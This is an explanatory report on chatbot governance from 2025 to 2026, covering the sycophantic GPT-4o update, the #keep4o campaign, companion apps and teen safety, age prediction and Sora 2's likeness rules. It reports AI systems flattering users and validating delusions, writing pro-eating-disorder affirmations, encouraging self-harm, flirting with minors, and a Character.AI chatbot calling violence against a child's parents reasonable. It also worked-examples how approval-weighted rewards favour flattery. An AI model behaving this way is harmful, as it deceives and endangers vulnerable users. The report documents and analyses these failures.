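On July 23, two weeks after the Grok posts, Trump signed an order restricting which language models federal agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires these models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Their developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

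The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance for agencies. New contracts would then have to include both principles, and a vendor that broke them and failed to fix the problem would pay for removing its model. The guidance could make exceptions for national security systems. The order does not regulate what companies sell to other customers, but a company may find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than maintain a separate one for the government.

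The order cites earlier controversies as examples of bias. One is a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and the Founding Fathers, an obvious reference to the Gemini pictures of 2024. Another is a model that objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's February Model Spec had included nearly the same scenario and required the model to answer that misgendering would be acceptable. The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and does not mention Grok.

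Vendors can show they meet the neutrality rule by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, without handing over the model. This favors companies that already publish such documents. Read literally, the rule might also let xAI sell a politically slanted model if the slant was in a prompt that users could easily read, although the model would still have to be truthful.

### A written rule and a live edit

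OpenAI took nine months to revise its rules and then had to train its models to follow them, while xAI could change Grok's political answers in a day. xAI could also withdraw a bad instruction quickly, but it tested its changes on the public. Unlike Grok's prompt, OpenAI's approach included tests for each principle and a ban on hateful content that took priority over the instruction to discuss anything. xAI said the July instructions led Grok to "ignore its core values" to be engaging.

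The two cases are hard to compare directly because ChatGPT mostly answers one person in private, while Grok was replying in public threads to people who wanted to provoke it. Musk also wanted a more provocative chatbot than OpenAI did, so a slower process at xAI might have produced a similar prompt with fewer accidents.

The two companies also differed in how consistently they kept their changes. OpenAI's later essay, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, still cited intellectual freedom as a reason not to impose the company's own moral views through its models. xAI added, removed and restored its line about political incorrectness within ten days, though Grok's answers mostly kept moving to the right. For a few days, public outrage changed how xAI pursued Musk's goal, but it did not change the goal itself.

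A written rule doesn't guarantee good behavior either. The February Spec also said OpenAI's models should not flatter people and should act as a "firm sounding board" for their ideas, but about ten weeks later OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

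## ChatGPT's flattery and the return of GPT-4o, April 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, and withdrew it within days. Just over three months later the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users complained that the new model was too cold. OpenAI brought the old model back for paying users, made the new one warmer, and spent the following year adding settings for tone.

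### The April update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin", but found it notable that the company had posted it on its news site at all. The second is much more detailed and gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
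| Sunday, April 27 | Edited the system prompt late at night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Published its first account |
| Friday, May 2 | Published its second account |

Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Some of the company's expert testers said the combined model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test scores and a trial in which users liked the model. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It didn't announce the change in advance because it expected few people to notice.

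People noticed the flattery almost immediately. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described complaints from users, AI experts and former executives that ChatGPT was endorsing even delusions and destructive ideas. In an example from Bloomberg, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." The user was trying to get a bad answer, so the example shows what ChatGPT could write, but not how often it gave such answers to people who were really ill.

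### Why approval ratings favored flattery

The update's new reward for thumbs-up ratings was one of several signals that OpenAI combined to score each answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone wants to put their savings into a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total, and training then makes flattery more likely, even though nobody intended to reward it. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used.

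Ratings favor flattery partly because people give them too early. Someone can rate business advice seconds after reading it, but may need a year to find out whether it was good. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The model's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so generally.

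Public ridicule pushed the company in the opposite direction. The same person can give both kinds of feedback, since someone may enjoy hearing that their own idea is brilliant and still laugh when ChatGPT tells a stranger the same thing. OpenAI's trial measured only how people reacted to their own conversations, so it could not show how those conversations would look to everyone else.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. These were sensible responses to the April failure, but a model that passes a sycophancy test can still seem cold to users, and testing a new model doesn't measure how much they will miss the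 old one.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users the same day. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Some users were already grieving the model, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

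Altman gave in the next day. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI watched how many did. He also disclosed that the system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower modes had broken for part of launch day, which made the model seem "way dumber". Some of the first complaints may have been about this fault rather than GPT-5's personality. By August 12, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Free users did not get it back.

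On August 15 OpenAI also began making GPT-5 warmer, because users had found it "too reserved and professional". The model would now add small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start". The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that this change had already caused its own backlash. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone about to launch a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" was appearing in its responses.

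GPT-5's coldness looks like an overcorrection for the flattery OpenAI rolled back in April, but the evidence is indirect. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* noted OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so the company had evidently worked on the problem. It did not say that this work had made the model colder, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The April rollback had not caused a comparable protest. The version of GPT-4o that people wanted restored in August was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, although critics considered it too eager to please as well.

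In September OpenAI kept ChatGPT's older voice mode available after hearing that it was "special to some folks". It had planned to retire the mode 30 days after the GPT-5 launch.

### How much did the flattery change?

OpenAI said its warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than the first version on the same internal tests it had used before. The release note gives no scores and refers readers to the model's system card, a technical report on safety, for details of the tests. It compares the warmer GPT-5 only with the first version, not with GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether the warmer model had moved partway back toward GPT-4o.

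In its August note, OpenAI defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". Its May description was broader and included more dangerous behavior, such as validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. A model could avoid insincere compliments and still agree with a user who believed that the neighbors were spying on them. OpenAI's assurance about compliments therefore does not establish whether the model still behaved in these more dangerous ways, although the company's tests may have covered more than its short definition suggests.

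*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy by applying clinical standards of psychological safety to several generations of GPT models. As far as its researchers knew, it was the first published study to measure what the protesters were claiming. It concluded that the models differed in something other than empathy, and interpreted the protest as grief over a broken attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But a new model can score as well on empathy as its predecessor and still be worse company for someone who liked the older model's jokes or the way it helped with a novel.

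### Who wanted GPT-4o back

The protesters organized under the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts written by only 381 accounts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Most of the remaining posts did not fit any of the researchers' categories.

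For some users, no other model could be the same companion. One, who had named theirs Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o and built their work around it. A person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a demand for rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share rose to 16 out of 31 among posts with words like "forced" or "imposed". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more or less likely to mention grief or friendship. Lai suggests that people resist more strongly when a company visibly takes an option away. That is plausible, but 31 posts are very few, and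 part of the association may just reflect vocabulary, since someone who complains of being forced is likely to talk about choice anyway.

Wu followed the campaign for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorting them with GPT-4o mini. Of the roughly 22,900 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two reasons.

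The demands had also broadened beyond getting the model back. Of the roughly 27,600 posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, 46% asked it to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and 21% objected to the company interfering with how the model behaved. One cause of these objections was OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, sometimes partway through, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly confirmed the practice in late September 2025.

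Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, only the sorting of reasons has been checked against a human reader, on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement on the main categories. The 6,270 accounts in the collection averaged about ten posts each, so the totals give a lot of weight to committed campaigners. Neither Wu's study nor Lai's shows what the typical ChatGPT user wanted.

People also disagree about what such a protest proves. Wu argues that people build up real value by using a particular model for a long time, and that a company should consider this before replacing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. Some people at OpenAI evidently had little sympathy for the campaign. In a November 2025 post, later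 deleted, a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

Both arguments have some force. A model trained partly on approval can become popular for reasons that aren't good for its users, so popularity alone is a poor reason to keep it. But it doesn't follow that every attached user was manipulated, and the concern hardly applies to someone who preferred GPT-4o for editing short stories.

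### The final retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with several other models. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

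The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o, because free users could not select the model and subscribers had to choose it over a newer default. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and 0.1% of 700 million is 700,000 people, though OpenAI based its percentage on daily users, who would have been fewer. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over self-harm by this time, which may have given it another reason to drop the model, but its announcement did not mention them.

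The campaign peaked around the retirement, when people posted more than at any other time in the eight months Wu studied. Some tried to build their own versions of the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) said the retirement would probably be permanent this time, and OpenAI did not reverse it.

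Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that connects its models to other companies' software. But on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The newest remaining fixed version was from November 2024, according to Wu, so even people who could build a replacement could not use quite the model they remembered.

OpenAI handled the second removal more carefully than the first, giving users 15 days' notice in January after giving them no transition period in August. By June 2026 its general rule was to keep a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing a successor. GPT-4o had stayed available in ChatGPT for 190 days after GPT-5's release, except for the few days in August when it was removed.

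### A swinging default or a choice of tones

One reading of these events is that OpenAI was responding to two groups in turn. People who disliked flattery pushed the company to reduce it in April 2025, and people who missed GPT-4o's warmth pushed the company to restore it in August. Both complaints were reasonable, and a single default tone could not satisfy both groups. On this reading, OpenAI should keep moving the default back and forth.

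OpenAI has kept adjusting it. These are some of the changes in its release notes, with a rough reading of the direction of each.

| Date | Change to ChatGPT's default tone | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 adds small acknowledgements | Warmer |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 becomes more conversational | Warmer |
| January 22, 2026 | A prompt edit makes GPT-5.2 more conversational | Warmer |
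| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes more "measured and grounded" | More restrained |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | More restrained |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 becomes more direct, with fewer needless emojis | More restrained |

The direction changed once in these nine months. None of the later changes led to a rollback, which suggests that the swings became smaller after August 2025, but OpenAI published no measurements to confirm this. Some of these changes also have little to do with the original dispute, since a person can want a warm model and still be tired of teasers.

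The other reading is that OpenAI has been moving toward letting people choose ChatGPT's personality. It promised a choice of default personalities in its first account of the April failure. In an August 2025 post quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, Altman wrote that the "real solution" was to let users customize ChatGPT's style much more. In November the company added or renamed several styles, including Friendly, Professional and Candid. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) linked that update to users who had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. In December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, so people who want different amounts of praise can adjust the same model.

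This explains the settings well, but not everything that happened. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, including a "warm and laid-back" one called Listener, but people still protested. Some may not have known about the personalities. For others, a tone setting could not replace a model they knew well. Some people who felt no attachment to the earlier model also wanted a choice. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, one English-speaking user complained only about GPT-5's reasoning and wished that the earlier model "were still available as a choice".

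OpenAI also still decides which options users have. In March 2026 it removed the Nerdy style, the source of the goblin metaphors, and moved everyone who had selected it to the default. People who never open the settings get the default too, so its tone still matters. The settings let people who care about tone change it instead of arguing over the default, but they don't meet the campaigners' main demands, which were to keep a particular model and to hold OpenAI accountable for removing it.

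## Companion apps, teenagers and adult content, 2023 to 2026

Some of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o had been using a general chatbot as a companion. Companion apps are designed for this, with characters that play friends, partners, celebrities or therapists. Two Google engineers founded the best known, Character.AI, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It was very popular with children, and the company said it was safe for anyone 13 or older.

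In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its characters. Soon afterward, reporters found many characters on the app with suicide as their theme, including one that discouraged a reporter from calling a crisis line, according to Dupré (2026) in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*.

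Over the next two years, chatbot companies faced growing pressure to protect minors. OpenAI also wanted to give adults more freedom, so it split users by age.

### Meta's rules and the Raine lawsuit

In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had held explicitly sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. In August, Reuters reported on a 200-page internal document of rules for what the chatbots could say. Under these rules, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe sexual acts to a child during role-play. Meta said that the document conflicted with its broader policies and that the company had changed the rules.

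The second report was harder for Meta to blame on a malfunction, because its own staff had written that flirting with children was allowed. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta then promised to train its models not to flirt with minors, and to refer them to experts instead of discussing self-harm. It also said it would keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role-play. Meta called these measures temporary and said further controls would follow.

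Also in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son links to expert help but had also coached and encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI promised parental controls within 120 days and released them in late September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and get notifications in some high-risk situations. Also in September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies affect children.

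### Altman's promise to adults

In October 2025, while the lawsuit and the inquiry were open, Altman announced that OpenAI could "safely relax" most of ChatGPT's restrictions. He said the company had new tools and had reduced "serious mental health issues". From December it would allow more kinds of content, including erotica, for "verified adults". On the same day, OpenAI named a council of eight experts to advise it on how AI affects mental health.

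According to Newsio's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't 'moral police of the world'*, the post "blew up" more than Altman expected. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group, called on OpenAI to reverse the decision, warning that sexualized chatbots cause real mental health harm. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not, and said ChatGPT would still not allow things that harm other people.

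*Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* reports that OpenAI soon reaffirmed the plan while also updating ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. But OpenAI missed the December date and then postponed the launch repeatedly. In September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, that the adult mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. The opponents have so far got the result they wanted, although they may have had little to do with the delays. OpenAI had made the plan depend on checking ages well enough to keep minors out, which turned out to be difficult.

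### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

On October 29, 2025, two weeks after Altman's posts, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by November 25. In the meantime it limited these chats, at first to two hours a day, and then lowered the limit until it reached zero. Microsoft, by contrast, had capped chats on Bing to give itself more time and then raised the cap.

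*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company attributed the ban partly to questions from regulators. The company also faced several lawsuits, including one in which two Texas families said a chatbot had told a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time.

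Character.AI's ban distressed some teenagers, who lost characters they talked to every day, Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, welcomed the ban but said Character.AI had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become dependent on its characters. She pointed out that adults can become dependent too.

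The ban was also incomplete because it covered only open-ended chat. Minors could still use other features, including a new one called Stories, as the Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a complaint. Character.AI had said it would give teenagers other ways to be creative, so it had openly planned for them to stay on the app. Whether that was reasonable depends on whether the danger came from long private conversations or from the characters themselves.

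### How age prediction works

A company that wants different rules for adults and minors has to find out which users are minors. It can ask users their age, but a 14-year-old who wants the adult version will lie. It can require an identity document from everyone, but many adults will refuse to send one to a chatbot company. Age prediction is a compromise in which a classifier estimates a user's age from how they use the product.

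OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would use such a system to automatically put minors under stricter rules. Its classifier uses the age of the account, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT, what they talk about and the age they gave. Character.AI's classifier relies partly on which characters a person chooses, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*.

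Developers typically train a classifier like this on accounts whose owners' ages they know. It then estimates how likely a new account is to belong to a minor. A single sign is weak evidence, since many parents and teachers also ask about algebra homework at four in the afternoon. Someone who does that every weekday, on a new account, and also asks how to talk to a girl in their class is more likely to be a teenager.

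The company then has to choose a cutoff, the estimated likelihood above which it treats someone as a minor. Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors.

| Cutoff | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| Lower | 95 | 5 | 135 |

With the lower cutoff, more than half of the people under the teenage rules are adults, even though the classifier correctly identifies 85% of adults.

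The classifier's mistakes give some minors the adult version and some adults the teenage version. In ChatGPT, the teenage version has tighter limits on subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. The model should also avoid violent first-person role-play, even if it isn't graphic, and users can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. A 40-year-old who uses ChatGPT to draft a war novel might find that it will no longer play the enemy soldier. To get the adult version back, they would have to convince the company that they are an adult, which usually requires providing more personal information. On Character.AI, an adult mistaken for a minor loses access to open-ended chats.

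Age-prediction errors matter more when the rules for adults and teenagers differ more. At present the adult version of ChatGPT also restricts erotica, so a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult doesn't get it. If OpenAI launched the adult mode using age prediction alone, the same mistake would give a child access to erotica. That is a good reason to delay, and Altman originally promised the mode to "verified" adults, which suggests a stricter check than an estimate.

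Waiting can reduce both kinds of error because the classifier has more behavior to analyze. OpenAI told Axios that a prediction can take up to two weeks (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). Until then, users get some extra protection, but less than in the teenage version. The delay matters most for someone who opens an account during a crisis.

Splitting users into groups is attractive because it lets the company act on opposite complaints at the same time. Under a single rule about romantic role-play, anything OpenAI does to reassure the parents of a 15-year-old also affects a 40-year-old who wants to write a love story. With separate rules for teenagers and adults, it can tighten one and loosen the other. Anthropic's special access for verified biologists is based on the same idea.

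OpenAI has so far introduced parental controls, age prediction and a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but it has not yet given adults the freedom Altman promised. Splitting users by age also doesn't address the complaint that the adult rules are too loose. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that by making a less harmful version for teenagers, OpenAI has admitted that it knowingly gives adults a more harmful one. That goes too far, since a restriction that protects a 13-year-old may only annoy an adult. But some of the teenage rules, such as not implying that the model has feelings, could plausibly help lonely adults too.

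### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) noted that the launch followed legal complaints blaming the chatbot for suicides. The product is a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. It includes reminders to take breaks and a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. OpenAI also extended its parental notifications to cover eating disorders.

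The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 in all. On October 7 its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them something safer.

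ChatGPT mostly followed the rules on content. It refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. It was worse at recognizing when someone needed help. After the launch, it failed to refer teenagers to a crisis service in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It also still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person, a trait that many of GPT-4o's admirers had wanted back.

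Some results were worse than before the launch, but the new mode may not have been the cause, since OpenAI updates ChatGPT often and may have changed something else in between. OpenAI replied that its own, much larger dataset showed ChatGPT displaying crisis hotlines to minors more often during the period. Such a rise is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers should have seen a hotline and didn't.

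The Institute and OpenAI disagreed most sharply about notifications to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about these subjects, so the Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI answered that linking a parent's account can take several hours, and that much of the testing took place before linking was complete. Either explanation fits the results, because the older accounts had both longer histories and enough time to finish linking. Telling the two apart would require repeating the test on a new account a day after linking it.

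Age prediction failed in the Institute's tests too. Testers registered accounts as adults, and none switched to the teenage version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI says it deliberately requires several signals, which is reasonable in some ways, since an adult might be writing dialogue for a child or asking a question for a daughter. But a plain statement of age, repeated over several days, is much stronger evidence than the hour at which someone logs in. The Institute tested for "many days", which may have been less than the two weeks OpenAI says age prediction can take.

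Part of the dispute was about what the product is for. Teenagers could delete a short prefix to leave study mode during hours their parents had set aside for it. The Institute counted this as a failure, but OpenAI said it had intended the feature to be flexible. A columnist in The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026) also found that the chatbot would still do a user's homework. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) disclosed that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which if anything would be a reason to judge the company less harshly.

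### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its users' data

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after it closed its chats to minors. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to the CBS News article *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

The ban was probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy. According to figures from Adams's court declaration, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, when teenagers could still chat freely. Its revenue from all sources never rose above $5.3 million a month. By the first eight months of 2026 it had cut computing costs to about $7 million a month, still more than it had ever earned in a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy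 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

The ban may still have hurt Character.AI. When the company announced it, fewer than 10% of its 20 million monthly users gave an age under 18, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, though the true share was presumably higher. However, every conversation cost the company money, so losing users who paid nothing would have reduced its losses.

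The bankruptcy also strengthened the main objection to age prediction, which is privacy. To estimate ages, a company has to analyze the habits and conversations of all its users, including adults. Jain had asked in 2025 how Character.AI would protect that information. A year later the company was trying to sell its platform along with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the sale would also include location-related data and the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that Character.AI had promised never to sell this data, and that the proposed contract put no meaningful limits on what the buyer could do with it.

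Character.AI announced the winning bid on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that the new owner would run the app and needed the chats so that people could keep their accounts, and that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would be transferred. The court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

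That exclusion works only when the company knows a user's age. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age classifier didn't catch it, the buyer could still get that teenager's chats. Better age prediction would help protect the teenager, but it would also require the company to study all its users more closely.

Age prediction has a reasonable defense on privacy grounds, because it mostly relies on information that a chatbot company already has and spares most adults from sending in a passport. OpenAI also limits what parents learn, since its notifications contain few details and parents can't read their teenager's conversations. These points don't settle how long a company should keep its guesses about a person, or who may take them over later.

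### Publicity, lawsuits and laws

Meta's change in August 2025 is the clearest case of publicity alone changing a rule. Within weeks of a Reuters report on the rule, Meta announced that it had removed it. Publicity also led Character.AI to remove individual characters. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who claimed to be a child. The company later removed it and others the Bureau had flagged. But Character.AI closed its chats to minors only after a year of lawsuits and questions from regulators. Bad press about Altman's plan for erotica led to a clarification but no immediate change.

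It is harder to tell what led OpenAI to add protections for teenagers. The Raine lawsuit was also major news, so OpenAI faced the legal claim and the publicity at the same time, and its promise of parental controls within weeks could have been a response to either. Continuing legal pressure better explains why OpenAI was still adding protections a year later.

New federal laws have played a smaller part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, so companies can quietly withdraw many of the safeguards they have adopted. The group is campaigning for such a law. States have been more active. In the Character.AI case, the attorneys general argued that the platform could not be sold without the protections that state consumer and companion-chatbot laws require.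 They announced their objection on November 24, and eight days later the company said it would leave minors' data out of the sale. The timing suggests that the objection helped, though the planned sale was also getting bad press.

App stores can remove an app without waiting for a court ruling. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed companion app with 11 million monthly users, from its App Store worldwide. Sorace (2026) reported in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* that the removal followed allegations that Talkie's characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children. Apple doesn't run the characters, so it couldn't change their rules for teenagers alone, and the removal applied to adults too.

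## Images of real people: Sora 2, Grok and Muse Image, October 2025 to July 2026

An image generator can harm even people who have never used it, by putting their faces into pictures they didn't agree to. The company that runs it therefore has to choose between an opt-in and an opt-out rule. Under an opt-in rule, users may depict a person or a character only after that person or the character's owner gives permission. Under an opt-out rule, users may do so until someone objects, which people who haven't heard of the product can't do.

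Between September 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Meta each released a tool that let users depict people or characters without asking permission. Each company changed its tool within about two weeks.

### Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, and an app for sharing them. Users could upload a video of themselves, called a cameo, and decide who else could put them in a scene. Sora 2 was not supposed to depict recognizable public figures without their consent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. But companies that owned copyrighted characters had to opt out to keep them out of videos, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025). One user put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*, and another had SpongeBob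 SquarePants give a speech as a dictator.

On October 3, Sam Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule that already covered people's faces. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2* interpreted this as letting owners opt out. Kicevski (2025), in *OpenAI backs off Sora 2 copyright approach*, wrote that Sora would refuse to depict copyrighted characters unless the owner had given permission. The second reading makes more sense, since owners could already opt out. Altman also said that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the launch, so the original default was deliberate.

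The rule for faces left a gap for dead people, who can't upload or refuse a cameo. Users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police (Michigan Public, 2025). His daughter Bernice King objected that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Fortune, 2025). On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop making videos of him for now.

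OpenAI acknowledged that people have "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. The pause presumably would also have stopped a teacher from making a respectful video about the civil rights movement. It covered only King, though other estates could ask OpenAI for the same treatment, CP24 (2025) reported. An opt-out rule therefore still applied to the dead two weeks after OpenAI had promised to move away from such a rule for characters. Users had also made controversial videos of the actor Robin Williams, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

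OpenAI closed Sora, so it is unclear whether these rules would have lasted. The app had passed a million downloads within five days, but by January 2026 it was no longer among the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of computing power. Web and app access was due to end on April 26, and developer access on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

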